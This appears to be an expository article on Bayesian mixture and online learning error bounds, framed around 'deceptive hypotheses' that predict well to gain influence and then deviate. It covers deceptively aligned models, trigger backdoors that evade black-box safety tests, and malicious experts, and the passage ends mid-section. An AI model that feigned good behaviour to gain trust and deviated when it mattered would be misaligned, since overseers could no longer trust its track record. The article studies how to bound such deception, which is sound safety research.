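# Online learning bounds on deceptive hypotheses in Bayesian mixtures

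## Background: predicting with a weighted mixture of hypotheses

A Bayesian mixture predicts a stream of data by combining many hypotheses about the process that generates it. Each hypothesis assigns probabilities to what will come next. The mixture averages these probabilities, giving more weight to the hypotheses that have predicted well so far. Ray Solomonoff studied a very general version in the 1960s and 1970s, and he and later researchers proved limits on the total error such a predictor can make.

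AI safety researchers took an interest in these limits because some hypotheses might be deceptive. A hypothesis can be any computer program, and a deceptive one predicts well only to gain influence over the mixture, then predicts falsely once doing so serves its own ends. The limits on total error apply to deceptive hypotheses just as they do to mistaken ones, but they don't limit the harm that a single false prediction can do.

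### Prediction in rounds

Online learning is the branch of machine learning theory that deals with data arriving one piece at a time. In each round, the learner makes a prediction, sees the actual outcome and updates. In the foreword to Orabona's textbook *Online Learning* (2019), Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi contrasts this with the traditional statistical approach, which fits a model to a training set and evaluates it on a separate test set. Statistical theory also assumes that every data point is an independent draw from one fixed distribution. Online learning theory drops that assumption and allows the data to come from a source that isn't random, or even from an adversary.

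The basic theory of mixtures assumes full feedback, meaning that the learner sees the correct answer after each prediction. Cesa-Bianchi's example of a learner that sees less is a spam filter that receives user feedback only on the emails it let through to the inbox.

### Hypotheses, weights and Bayes' rule

A hypothesis is a rule that gives a probability for each possible next outcome, based on the whole history so far. The probability h(x) that hypothesis h assigns to a sequence x is the product of the probabilities it gives to each outcome in x. The learner starts with a finite or countable class of hypotheses and gives each one a positive prior weight w(h), its probability before any data. These weights sum to one.

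Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, offer a standard choice in which the hypotheses are computer programs and a program's prior weight is proportional to 2^-ℓ, where ℓ is its length in bits. Each extra bit therefore halves the weight. Any weight can be converted into a description length in the same way, so a hypothesis of weight 2^-k has a length of k bits. The choice of programming language changes which programs are short, and Cohen and colleagues see no clear criterion for choosing one.

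After the data x, each hypothesis has a posterior weight, which follows from Bayes' rule:

posterior weight of h = w(h) × h(x) / ξ(x)

ξ(x) is the sum of w(g) × g(x) over every hypothesis g in the class. The learner can update the weights after each round by multiplying each one by the probability its hypothesis gave to the outcome, then rescaling the weights to sum to one. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) compares the hypotheses to committee members whose opinions count more when their theories are more plausible given the data.

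The mixture prediction is the average of the hypotheses' predictions, using the posterior weights. An alternative that takes less computation is MAP (maximum a posteriori) prediction, which uses only the hypothesis with the highest posterior weight.

### An example with three hypotheses

Suppose the data are a sequence of zeros and ones, and the learner considers three hypotheses:

- Hypothesis A gives a 1 the probability 0.8 in every round.
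- Hypothesis B gives a 1 the probability 0.5 in every round.
- Hypothesis C gives a 1 the probability 0.8 in the first two rounds and 0.1 in the third.

The prior weights are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. Before any data, the mixture's probability of a 1 is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.65. The first outcome is a 1, so the learner multiplies the three weights by 0.8, 0.5 and 0.8, which gives 0.24, 0.25 and 0.16. It then divides each by their sum, 0.65, so that the weights again total one. The second outcome is also a 1, and the learner repeats the update.

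| | Weight of A | Weight of B | Weight of C | Mixture's probability that the next outcome is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any data | 0.300 | 0.500 | 0.200 | 0.650 |
| After one 1 | 0.369 | 0.385 | 0.246 | 0.685 |
| After two 1s | 0.431 | 0.281 | 0.288 | 0.514 |

Hypothesis B has lost weight because it assigned both outcomes a lower probability than the others did. MAP prediction would have used B in the first two rounds and would now use A, which predicts a probability of 0.8. The mixture stays at 0.514, mainly because C still holds more than a quarter of the weight and predicts a 0.

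MAP prediction is closer than mixture prediction to common practice in machine learning. In *Asymptotics of Discrete MDL for Online Prediction*, Poland and Hutter (2005) point out that fitting a neural network with suitable regularization (a penalty that discourages overfitting) amounts to an approximate search for the MAP hypothesis, and that only the resulting model is then used for prediction. But their error bounds for MAP prediction are exponentially worse than those for the mixture.

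### Loss, divergence and regret

The usual measure of error for probabilistic forecasts is log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to what happened. In the example from *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023), a forecast of a 30% chance of rain, followed by rain, has a loss of -log 0.3, which is about 1.2 with natural logarithms. A forecast that gives probability 1 to the wrong outcome has an infinite loss.

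Regret is the learner's total loss minus that of the best member of a comparison class, here the class of hypotheses. Over the first two rounds of the example, the mixture's log loss is 0.81 and the best hypotheses, A and C, each have a loss of 0.45, so the regret is 0.36. Theorists use this relative measure because the data may come from any source, and no learner is guaranteed a low absolute loss on data that no hypothesis in the class predicts well.

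If the data come from a true probability distribution p, the Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how far the learner's forecast q is from p. It is the sum over outcomes of p × log(p/q), and it equals the expected extra log loss from forecasting q instead of p. It is zero only when the two agree. If A is the true hypothesis, the mixture's divergence from it is 0.054 in the first round, 0.034 in the second and 0.176 in the third. If C had kept predicting like A, the third-round divergence would have been 0.019.

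Realizability is the assumption that the true hypothesis is in the class and has positive prior weight. Under this assumption, a statement about regret becomes a statement about actual error. Nick Littlestone introduced the classical setting in 1988. In that setting, the learner predicts plain labels and the true rule is never wrong, so the regret is the number of mistakes the learner makes, as *On the Computational Landscape of Replicable Learning* (2024) explains.

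Published views differ on how restrictive this assumption is. Hutter argues in *Convergence and Loss Bounds for Bayesian Sequence Prediction* that it is not a serious constraint if the class is large enough, for instance all computable distributions. Cohen and colleagues, including Hutter, rely on the assumption throughout but write that it is infeasible in many contexts, since a computational model of a person will never match the person exactly.

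*Embedded Agency* (2019) notes that without realizability, a mixture still predicts nearly as well as the best hypothesis it contains. But its weights can oscillate forever, its probabilities may be badly calibrated, and its estimates of hidden variables may be poor. If the true hypothesis is missing, the best predictor in the class so far may be a deceptive hypothesis, in which case low regret against it is a weak guarantee.

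### Deceptive hypotheses

Hypothesis C could be an innocent mistake, such as a theory that the process changes in round three. A hypothesis is deceptive if it predicts well in order to gain or keep influence and later predicts falsely on purpose. Each deliberate false prediction is a deviation. Other writers call deceptive hypotheses malign or treacherous, or refer to them as daemons or mesa-optimizers.

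A hypothesis might have goals, because a program good enough to predict a complicated world may contain something that reasons and pursues them. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* makes this argument for the class of all programs. Some of those programs simulate universes, some of the universes contain agents, and the agents would have an incentive to alter the simulation's output if they knew that a predictor was relying on it. A commenter on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, a post that announced the work of Cohen and colleagues, describes a simulated alien civilization that predicts well so that Bayesian updating will select it, and later turns against the learner.

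Paul Christiano's *Handling adversarial errors* gives a less exotic version based on selection. A training process keeps the models that perform well. A model can perform well because it does the task it was trained for, or because it has something like a survival instinct and recognizes that it must perform well to survive. The two kinds of model behave alike as long as survival depends on performance. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* applies the term "deceptively aligned" to whole AI systems that pretend to be benign during training so that they can cause harm later.

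Bayesian updating cannot distinguish A from C before their predictions differ. Whenever they make the same prediction, Bayes' rule multiplies their weights by the same number, so the ratio between the weights does not change. In the example, C's weight grows from 0.2 to 0.288 over two updates but remains two thirds of A's. As Christiano notes, a rival that starts out almost as likely as the real hypothesis and makes nearly the same predictions will remain almost as likely indefinitely. If a 1 comes up in the third round, C's weight falls to one twelfth of A's, but by then the learner has already made its prediction. MAP prediction could have done even worse. If the prior weights of A and C had been swapped, C would have had the largest weight after two rounds, and the MAP learner would have predicted a 1 with a probability of only 0.1.

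Testing a model before deployment has the same problem. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, studies models that behave exactly like a safe model except on trigger inputs, which are rare in tests and more common in deployment. If a random test input is a trigger with probability ε, an evaluator needs about ln(1/η)/ε tests to see at least one trigger with probability 1 - η. If one test input in a million is a trigger, a 95% chance of seeing one takes about three million tests. With 100,000 tests, the evaluator will most likely see nothing unusual. Srivastava proves that in this regime any estimate of the deployment risk can be off, on average, by at least a fifth of the extra risk from the triggers.

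These figures assume that a trigger can appear in testing. A deceptive hypothesis could have a trigger that testers can't reproduce, such as a later date or a decision with real stakes. Then ε is zero and no number of tests is enough. Srivastava's limits apply to evaluators who see only a model's outputs, and examining the model's internals may reveal more.

### Why worst-case bounds appeal

One response would be to find and remove the deceptive hypotheses, but this requires a way to recognize them other than by their predictions so far. Another would be to assume something about when a learner's errors occur, for example that they do not cluster in the most important rounds. Christiano knew of no good assumptions of this kind and suspected that there are fundamental obstacles to finding any.

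A worst-case bound avoids both problems. It limits the mixture's total error for any set of rival hypotheses, whatever they compute or try to achieve, so there is no need to identify the deceptive ones or guess their plans. The proof uses only the prior weight of the true hypothesis and the fact that hypotheses lose weight when they make false predictions.

"Worst case" can mean different things, however. Hutter distinguishes bounds that hold for every possible data sequence from bounds on expected error over data drawn from the true distribution. Hutter's own bounds are of the second kind, so they are worst-case over the rival hypotheses but not over the data, and they require realizability.

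Some researchers doubt that worst-case reasoning fits the way AI systems are trained. According to *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method for neural networks, is not an adversary. If the space it searches contains a few misaligned models, the danger depends on how common they are, because a model has no effect unless someone runs it. This objection is weaker for a true Bayesian mixture, which uses every hypothesis in every round. But even there, each hypothesis affects the prediction only in proportion to its weight, so the danger depends on how much prior weight the bad hypotheses have.

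The practical usefulness of such a bound depends partly on its size. The classical bound for mixtures grows with the logarithm of one over the true hypothesis's prior weight, while bounds for other learners grow much faster as that weight shrinks. Some results depend instead on the weight ratio, which is the total prior weight of the deceptive hypotheses divided by the prior weight of the true one. In the example, if C is deceptive and A is true, the ratio is two thirds. Nobody knows the ratio for realistic classes of hypotheses, and estimates differ enormously.

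The other is whether even one error is too many. A bound on total error does not specify when the errors will occur, and a deceptive hypothesis would predict correctly until the round in which a false prediction does the most damage. A few badly timed errors are tolerable in a system that recommends films, but not in one where an error could be a catastrophe, meaning an error so harmful that even one is unacceptable. Some learners therefore do not act when their leading hypotheses disagree. Instead, they make a query, asking the demonstrator (the human whose behaviour they imitate) to decide. This replaces some errors with queries, and the bound then has to show that there are few enough queries for a person to answer them all.

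## Solomonoff's bound on the total error of a mixture

If the true hypothesis is in the class and has prior weight w, the mixture's expected total divergence from it is at most ln(1/w), no matter how long the data continue. Solomonoff published the first version of this theorem in 1978.

### The proof

Call the true hypothesis μ. The mixture's probability for a sequence x is a sum with one term per hypothesis. None of the terms is negative, and one of them is w × μ(x). The sum is therefore at least as large as that term:

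ξ(x) ≥ w × μ(x)

Theorists call this property dominance. Dividing and taking logarithms gives

ln(μ(x) / ξ(x)) ≤ ln(1/w)

The left side is the mixture's total log loss on x minus that of μ. The argument has not yet used the assumption that μ is true, so the inequality holds for every sequence and for every hypothesis in the class, with w replaced by that hypothesis's weight.

Bayes' rule gives another way to see this. The posterior weight of μ is w × μ(x) / ξ(x), so the regret against μ is the logarithm of the factor by which its weight has grown. No weight can exceed 1, so the factor is at most 1/w and the regret is at most ln(1/w). In the earlier example, hypothesis A's weight rose from 0.3 to 0.431 in two rounds, which gives the same regret as before, ln(0.431/0.3) ≈ 0.36. A third 1 would raise the weight to 0.671 and the regret to about 0.8. The regret against A cannot exceed ln(1/0.3),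 or about 1.2.

The next step assumes that the data come from μ. The probability of a sequence is a product of one probability per round, so the logarithm above is a sum of one term per round. Averaged over the outcomes that μ might produce next, the term for round t is the Kullback-Leibler divergence d_t between μ's forecast and the mixture's. Hence

E[d_1 + d_2 + … + d_n] = E[ln(μ(x) / ξ(x))] ≤ ln(1/w)

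where E is the average over data drawn from μ. Hutter gives the proof in this form. The number of rounds, n, does not appear on the right, so the limit also holds for an endless sequence.

Pinsker's inequality turns this into a limit on the errors in the probabilities. The inequality is a² ≤ 2d, where a is the sum of the absolute differences between the two forecasts' probabilities. With only two possible outcomes, both differences have size a/2, so the square of each is at most d/2. The expected total of the squared differences in the probability of a 1 is therefore at most ½ ln(1/w). With more outcomes, the differences still sum to zero, so none is larger than a/2 in size. The sum of their squares is then at most a²/2, which is at most d, so the expected total of these sums is at most ln(1/w).

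If the true hypothesis is 20 bits long, its weight w is about one in a million, ln(1/w) is 13.9, and the limit for binary data is 6.9. Each round in which the mixture's probability is off by more than 0.1 adds more than 0.01 to the total squared error, so the expected number of such rounds is below 700.

### Other classes and other losses

Solomonoff's theorem concerned binary data and the class of all programs. *Three Kinds of Probabilistic Induction* (Solomonoff, 2003) restates it as a bound on the expected total squared error, which is less than ½ ln(1/w). The term ln(1/w) is roughly K ln 2, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the source of the data, so the bound is about 0.35 per bit of program.

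Hutter extended the theorem to any countable class, any positive weights and any finite set of outcomes. *Concentration and Confidence for Discrete Bayesian Sequence Predictors* (2013) also allows a countably infinite set of outcomes.

Hutter also bounds the losses that result when a learner acts on the forecasts. In each round, the learner chooses the action with the lowest expected loss according to the mixture, and the loss is between 0 and 1. Let L be the expected total loss of someone who knows μ and acts optimally. The learner's expected total loss exceeds L by at most

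2D + 2√(L × D)

where D is the expected total divergence, itself at most ln(1/w). If chance alone would cost the informed person 10,000, a learner whose true hypothesis has 20 bits loses at most about 770 more. If the informed person would lose nothing, the limit is 28. The theorem assumes that the learner's actions do not affect the data, which is untrue of many AI systems.

### Counting errors when the true hypothesis is deterministic

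A simpler argument works if μ is deterministic, meaning that it gives probability 1 to a single outcome in every round. The learner predicts the outcome to which the mixture gives the highest probability. Since μ gives the actual outcome probability 1, Bayes' rule divides the weight of μ by the probability that the mixture gave that outcome, so the weight never falls. If the prediction was wrong, that probability was at most one half, so the weight at least doubles. The weight starts at w and can't exceed 1, so the learner makes at most log2(1/w) wrong predictions.

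If the true hypothesis is k bits long, the mixture therefore makes at most k errors. This bound is stronger than the previous ones because it limits the actual number of errors, not just the average. It is also slightly tighter than Hutter's general formula, which gives a limit of 28 errors where the doubling argument gives 20. The bound holds whether the other hypotheses are deterministic or random.

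The halving algorithm is a special case. It starts with N deterministic hypotheses of equal weight, deletes each one at its first error and predicts with the majority of those that remain. Each wrong prediction by the algorithm removes at least half of the remaining hypotheses, so if one hypothesis is perfect, the algorithm makes at most log2 N errors.

The limit can be far from tight. For a million hypotheses, each of which answers "yes" for one item and "no" for all others, the formula allows 19 errors. But a learner that answers "no" until its first error makes at most one, because that error reveals the true hypothesis. Littlestone proved that, given enough rounds, the best possible learner's worst-case number of errors is exactly the Littlestone dimension of the class. This is the largest number of yes-or-no questions, each of which may depend on the earlier answers, such that every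 pattern of answers fits some hypothesis in the class. *Optimal Randomized Proper Online Learning* (Chase and Mehalel, 2026) builds on Littlestone's result.

### Expert advice: learning without a true hypothesis

If no hypothesis is perfect, the halving algorithm may delete all of them. The weighted majority algorithm instead reduces a hypothesis's weight after each error, for example by half. When the weighted majority is wrong, at least half of the total weight is halved, so the total falls to at most three quarters of what it was. A hypothesis with prior weight w that has made m errors still has a weight of w × 2^-m. The total must be at least this large, so the learner makes at most about 2.4 × (m + log2(1/w)) errors. If the best hypothesis has a prior weight of 2^-20 and makes 10 errors, the learner makes no more than 72.

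Hedge, an algorithm by Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire, removes the factor of 2.4 by choosing at random which hypothesis to follow, with probability proportional to its weight. After each round, it multiplies every weight by e^(-η × loss), where η is the learning rate. With η tuned to the number of rounds T, the expected regret against a hypothesis of weight w is at most √(T × ln(1/w) / 2). For a hypothesis of weight 2^(-20), or 20 bits, this bound is about 2,600 over a million rounds, or less than 0.003 per round.

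Bayes' rule is the same update with log loss and η = 1, since exponentiating the negative log loss gives the probability the hypothesis assigned to the outcome. The regret under log loss has a bound that does not grow with time, while under general losses it can grow as √T.

Expert-advice theorems hold for any data, but they compare the learner only with the best hypothesis available. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) gives a newer regret theorem for mixtures over all programs, also without assumptions about the source of the data. A program can do much better than the mixture only if its code contains information about the data that the mixture lacked.

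### Whose prior weight counts

The w in ln(1/w) is the prior weight of the true hypothesis. The weight of the deceptive hypothesis does not appear, so these theorems do not imply that a deceptive hypothesis with a tiny prior weight can do little harm.

A deceptive hypothesis's influence depends on its weight relative to that of the true hypothesis. Suppose the true hypothesis has 20 bits and a deceptive one has 15. The deceptive hypothesis starts with only about 1/33,000 of the total weight, but this is 32 times the weight of the true one. If both predict perfectly while the data rule out everything else, the deceptive hypothesis ends up with 97% of the weight and dominates the mixture's predictions. If the true hypothesis had 5 bits instead, it would outweigh the deceptive one by about a thousand to one.

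The formula ln(1/w) limits the error that all the rivals cause together, whether they are deceptive or merely mistaken. Enlarging the class can weaken this limit, because the weights must sum to one and any weight given to new hypotheses must come from the old ones. The effect is mild. If the true hypothesis's weight falls from one in a thousand to one in a million, the deterministic limit rises from about 10 errors to about 20.

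### Why MAP prediction can do so much worse

For MAP prediction, Poland and Hutter prove that the expected total squared error is at most 21/w, where w is the prior weight of the true hypothesis. They also study a variant that picks the best hypothesis separately for each possible next outcome, for which the bound is 1/w + ln(1/w). If the true hypothesis is 20 bits long, 1/w is about a million.

Their example shows that errors on this scale can occur. It has N hypotheses of equal weight. The true one always predicts 1. Each of the others predicts 1s until it switches to 0s, the first in round one, the second in round two, and so on. The data are all 1s, so each of the first N - 1 rounds refutes one hypothesis and leaves the rest tied. In each of these rounds, Poland and Hutter's variant gives 0 and 1 equal probability. Ordinary MAP prediction can do even worse. It is wrong in all N - 1 rounds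 if ties always go to the hypothesis that is about to fail, or if that hypothesis always has very slightly more weight.

On the same data, the mixture assigns probability 1/N to a 0 in the first round, because only one of the N hypotheses predicts it, then 1/(N - 1) in the second round, and so on. With N = 1,000, MAP prediction can make 999 errors, while a learner that follows the weighted majority makes at most one, when only two hypotheses remain. The mixture's total log loss is ln 1,000, or about 6.9. This is exactly ln(1/w), so the bound can't be improved in general. Deceptive hypotheses that each wait for a different moment to deviate would produce this pattern.

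Poland and Hutter also give a milder example, in which the data are fair coin flips and the rival hypotheses are coins with different biases. The total error of MAP prediction is again proportional to 1/w, but the error shrinks steadily for a very long time, which they consider tolerable in practice. Other researchers had already proved that this milder behaviour always occurs when the data are independent draws from one fixed distribution and the prior weights fall off fast enough. The example with N switching hypotheses shows that some such assumption is necessary.

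Choosing hypotheses at random also helps. Chase and Mehalel study learners that must use a single hypothesis from the class in each round. A deterministic learner of this kind can be wrong every time, even with the simple class in which each hypothesis answers "yes" for only one item. If the learner chooses at random and the data source cannot predict its choices, the expected number of errors over T rounds is at most of order L log T, where L is the Littlestone dimension. The best earlier bound was of order L log^6 T, and for some classes log T is the best possible. The deterministic learner therefore fails because its choice is predictable, not merely because it uses one hypothesis at a time. But in a round where the random learner picks a deceptive hypothesis, no other hypothesis moderates the prediction.

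### When errors come and what they cost

A finite total error does not imply that the error in round t shrinks faster than 1/t, because the errors need not fall steadily. Solomonoff drew that conclusion, and Poland and Hutter point out the mistake. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) gives a more careful version for deterministic data, in which the error is below 1/t in all but a vanishing fraction of rounds. This still allows large errors in rounds one thousand, one million and one billion, and a deceptive hypothesis could choose those rounds on purpose.

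Late errors can also occur without deception. Solomonoff imagines asking a system about algebra until it rarely makes mistakes, then switching to linguistics, where it makes mistakes again. A source that covers both subjects has a longer description than one that covers algebra alone, so its prior weight is lower and the theorem allows more total error. Good performance in algebra therefore does not show that most of this error has already occurred.

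The bound also applies to an average over possible data, so a particular run can exceed it, except in the deterministic case. In a pair of hypotheses from *Concentration and Confidence for Discrete Bayesian Sequence Predictors*, the true one is a fair coin and the other predicts only 1s. With equal weights, the expected total divergence is at most 0.69. But one run in 1,024 starts with ten 1s, after which the mixture assigns almost all its probability to another 1, and the divergence in that round alone is 3.1.

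The theorems about decisions assume a maximum loss per round. If one wrong action can cause a million times the loss of an ordinary error, the limit on total loss is a million times higher.

The total may also include errors on much that the user does not care about. A program that sorts films into black-and-white and colour needs to get only the labels right, and the rule is simple. But if the films are part of the data stream, the true hypothesis must describe them too and could be enormous. Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, prove that for the mixture over all programs, the total error on the predictable part alone can be infinite. In a stream where every bit appears twice, the error on the second copies tends to zero, but for some streams too slowly for the sum to be finite. No program generates these streams, so Solomonoff's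 theorem does not cover them, and a computable random source produces one with probability zero.

Bauwens and Kuznetsov also prove that if a k-bit program computes the labels within a fixed time limit, the sum of the squared errors on the labels is at most of order k³ log⁴ k, however complicated the inputs are. The problem doesn't arise for a mixture whose hypotheses take the inputs as given and predict only the labels. Even the unsquared errors then have a finite sum. Cohen and colleagues' imitator uses this kind of mixture, since its hypotheses model the demonstrator and not the environment.

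### Computing the mixture

No computer can calculate the mixture over all programs exactly. Solomonoff suggests adding up as many high-weight hypotheses as time allows, but notes that we cannot know whether a given hypothesis has the highest weight. Cohen and colleagues propose a class of programs that run in linear time, which makes their learner computable. A smaller class requires less computation but is more likely to leave out the true hypothesis.

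The size of the limit also depends on the programming language, which determines how long the true hypothesis is. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) notes that a poor enough choice of language makes the limit arbitrarily large. Solomonoff sees this dependence as useful, because a researcher can build prior knowledge into the language and so shorten the programs that are likely to be true.

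Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, examine what remains of the theorem when a trained model only approximates the mixture. Their starting point is that a neural network trained with log loss on sequences from many different sources would, if training were perfect, predict exactly like the mixture of those sources. Real training leaves a gap. Let η be the network's expected total log loss on such sequences, in bits, minus that of the exact mixture. Li and Teng prove that in an environment of prior weight w, the network's total squared error is at most about

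1.1 × (log2(1/w) + η/w)

The second term can be huge. With a weight of 20 bits and a gap of 0.01 bits, the limit is about 11,500, compared with 13.9 for the exact mixture.

Li and Teng show that the η/w term is unavoidable in the worst case. They take a history that has a very small probability q under the mixture but is certain in one environment, and replace the predictions that follow it with coin flips. Each replacement adds at most q bits to the average loss, so a gap of η allows about η/q useless predictions in a row. Average performance hardly changes, because the network's extra squared error across all environments, weighted by the prior, is at most 0.69η. A model could therefore match the mixture almost perfectly in training and still fail for thousands of rounds in a rare situation.

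More training data from rare environments would help. If a family of these environments makes up a fraction λ of the training data, the term η/w becomes of order η/λ, on average over the family. But the developers would have to know in advance which environments to include.

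## How much error one deceptive hypothesis can cause

The error a single deceptive hypothesis can cause depends on its odds against the true hypothesis. Each deviation lowers these odds, so the number of effective deviations has a limit that is easy to calculate.

### The odds after each deviation

Call the true hypothesis μ and the deceptive one ν. After the data x, the odds of ν against μ are

odds = w(ν) × ν(x) / (w(μ) × μ(x))

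Each round multiplies the odds by the probability that ν gave to the actual outcome, divided by the probability that μ gave to it.

Suppose μ is deterministic, so it always assigns probability 1 to the actual outcome. If ν deviates with certainty, it assigns probability 0 to that outcome, so its weight drops to zero and no later data can restore it. If ν instead assigns probability q to the actual outcome, the deviation multiplies its odds relative to μ by q.

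A deceptive hypothesis with a large head start can therefore deviate many times. In the discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Christiano says it would not be surprising if, among models a trillion bits long, the intended model took 100 bits more to specify than an effective deceptive one. The starting odds would then be 2^100 in favor of ν. With q = 1/4, each deviation reduces ν's advantage by two bits, so the odds are even after 50 deviations. For most of those deviations, the mixture gives the false outcome a probability of almost exactly 3/4. If ν keeps deviating after that, the probability is 0.38 at the next deviation, then 0.15, then 0.04.

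In general, μ catches up after ln(starting odds) / ln(1/q) deviations. For starting odds of 2^100, this gives:

| Probability q left on the true outcome | Deviations until μ catches up | Total probability given to false outcomes by then |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1/1,024 | 10 | 10 |
| 1/4 | 50 | 37 |
| 1/2 | 100 | 50 |
| 0.9 | 658 | 65 |
| 0.99 | 6,897 | 68 |

Many small deviations add up to a larger total than a few large ones. The total in the last column cannot exceed ln(2^100), or 69.3, because 1 - q is at most ln(1/q). If there are two possible outcomes and the learner acts on the more probable one, deviations with q above 1/2 have no effect, and the learner makes at most about 100 errors, matching the doubling argument for deterministic hypotheses.

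If μ is random, the log odds of ν against μ fall on average by the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two forecasts. Suppose a demonstrator chooses between two actions with equal probability, and ν assigns them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. The divergence is only 0.02 per round, so μ's weight is expected to take about 3,400 rounds to reach ν's. The shifts of 0.1 then add up to 340, far more than in the deterministic case, and only the sum of squared errors has a fixed limit.

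The odds also fall only when the learner sees the outcome. *Handling adversarial errors* considers a learner that receives feedback on a random 1% of its decisions. It then makes about 100 bad decisions for each one it learns from, so the 50 deviations become about 5,000. If developers release a version that no longer learns, the number of bad decisions has no limit.

### Whether good prediction can raise the odds

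A deceptive hypothesis might try to improve its odds by predicting well before it deviates. This is impossible if μ is deterministic, because no prediction can beat a perfect one. If μ is random, ν gains on μ whenever it gives the actual outcome a higher probability than μ did. But it loses whenever it gives a lower one, and on average it cannot come out ahead. The expected factor by which a round multiplies the odds is the sum over outcomes o of

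μ(o) × ν(o) / μ(o) = ν(o)

These probabilities sum to at most 1. The likelihood ratio ν(x) / μ(x) is therefore a nonnegative martingale, a quantity that is never negative and whose expected next value equals its present value. (If ν gives some probability to outcomes that μ rules out, the expected value falls, and the ratio is a supermartingale.)

Ville's inequality (1939) states that such a quantity, starting at 1, ever reaches c with probability at most 1/c. *Bits per Spike as a Betting Game* (2026) explains the likelihood ratio as the wealth of a player who starts with one unit and bets on each outcome at odds that would be fair if the baseline forecast were true. Fair bets don't change expected wealth, so if the player stops on reaching c, the expected final wealth is at most 1, and the probability of finishing with c is therefore at most 1/c.

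A deceptive hypothesis that starts with odds of 1 to 1,000 relative to μ therefore has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of ever reaching even odds with μ. If a deviation cuts its odds to a quarter of their previous value, the chance that they ever return to that value is at most one in four.

The inequality is exact in the earlier example of a fair coin and a rival that predicts only 1s, where the ratio reaches 1,024 with probability 1/1,024. It is loose when the ratio jumps past c, as *Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot* (2024) points out. If ν gives probability 1 to outcomes that have probability 1/3 under μ, the ratio goes from 1 to 3, 9 and 27. To exceed 10, it must reach 27, which happens with probability 1/27, well below the bound of 1/10.

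de la Peña, Klass and colleagues (2026), in *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values*, replace the inequality with an equation. For likelihood ratios, c times the true probability of reaching c, plus a term for the overshoot, equals the probability of reaching c if ν were true. A patient deceptive hypothesis copies μ until it deviates, so even by its own forecasts the ratio stays at 1 during this time. Its chance of gaining on μ is then zero, well below the 1/c that Ville's inequality allows. To have any chance of gaining, it must make predictions that differ from those of μ, and these lower the logarithm of its odds on average.

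The same argument covers all the rivals of μ together. The reciprocal of μ's posterior weight is ξ(x) / (w(μ) × μ(x)). Because the mixture ξ is a probability distribution, this quantity can't rise in expectation either. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* compares it to a stock that no one can expect to profit from holding. With probability at least 1 - δ, the posterior weight of μ never falls below δ times its prior weight. If the prior weight is 2^-20, the chance that the posterior weight ever falls below 2^-30 is at most 1/1,024. According to *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020), the argument also holds for a learner that updates its weights only in rounds when it queries a human.

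### Gaining credit on trivial details

The martingale argument requires realizability. If the class contains only imperfect honest hypotheses, a deceptive hypothesis can gain posterior weight relative to all of them by predicting some of the data better than they do.

Christiano gives an example in which we know only that a predictor does at least as well overall as any strategy a human could carry out. The data contain trivial details that look random to humans but that the predictor can forecast. Each correct forecast of a trivial detail can offset one completely wrong prediction when someone relies on the predictor for an important decision. If there are more trivial details than important decisions, the predictor can be wrong on every important decision and still match human performance overall.

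In a Bayesian mixture, a deceptive hypothesis ν can regain the weight it loses by deviating if it predicts other details better than the honest hypotheses do. Suppose each detail is a zero or a one, the honest hypotheses give each value a probability of 1/2, and ν always predicts it correctly. Each detail then doubles the odds of ν against the honest hypotheses, a gain of one bit. If the honest hypotheses are certain of the right answer and ν gives it a probability of q = 1/4, ν loses two bits, so two details offset one deviation. A data stream with a thousand such details a day would offset 500 deviations a day, indefinitely. Low regret against the honest hypotheses doesn't prevent this, because ν has a lower total loss than they do.

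Christiano's remedy is to compare the predictor with simple modifications of itself. The comparison class could contain every strategy that a human could carry out while consulting the predictor. One such strategy uses the predictor for trivial details and human judgement for important decisions. This strategy does as well as the predictor on the trivial details, so the predictor's accuracy there cannot offset its failures on important decisions. A predictor with low regret against this strategy therefore cannot fail at many important decisions.

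A mixture could include such a combined hypothesis directly. If its description is 100 bits longer than ν's, and human judgement is reliably correct on the important decisions, then ν can again deviate only about 50 times with q = 1/4. But the combined hypothesis needs a rule for identifying the important decisions, and its predictions on them are only as good as the human's. Christiano also finds the remedy unsatisfying because the comparison class depends on the predictor being judged, so it is not a fixed standard.

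### Experts that try to maximize the learner's loss

*Optimal Adversarial Policies in the Multiplicative Learning System with a Malicious Expert* (Etesami, Kiyavash and colleagues, 2020) presents a simple model of the same problem, drawn from research on expert advice. Two experts answer yes-or-no questions and start with equal weights. The honest expert is right with probability r in each round. The malicious expert knows the right answers and tries to maximize the learner's total loss. The learner predicts the weighted average of the two answers, and its loss is the distance between this prediction and the truth. Each error multiplies an expert's weight by a fixed factor, such as 1/2, as in the weighted majority algorithm.

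With a factor of 1/2, a malicious expert that always lies adds at most about 1.3 to the learner's total loss, no matter how long the game lasts. Its share of the weight falls from 1/2 to 1/3, 1/5 and 1/9 as the honest expert gives right answers. Etesami and colleagues prove that if the malicious expert must fix all its answers in advance, no other plan does much better. In this setting, the learner's average loss approaches 1 - r over many rounds, the same as the honest expert's, so even a clever attacker adds almost nothing to it. Etesami and colleagues still interpret their result as a sign of fragility, because a naive attacker does almost as much damage as a clever one.

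An expert that can react to events does lasting damage. *Malicious Experts versus the multiplicative weights algorithm in online prediction* (Bayraktar, Poor and Zhang, 2020) analyses a simple strategy in which the malicious expert lies while it has half the weight. Once a lie reduces its weight, it tells the truth until a mistake by the honest expert restores its weight to one half, and then it lies again.

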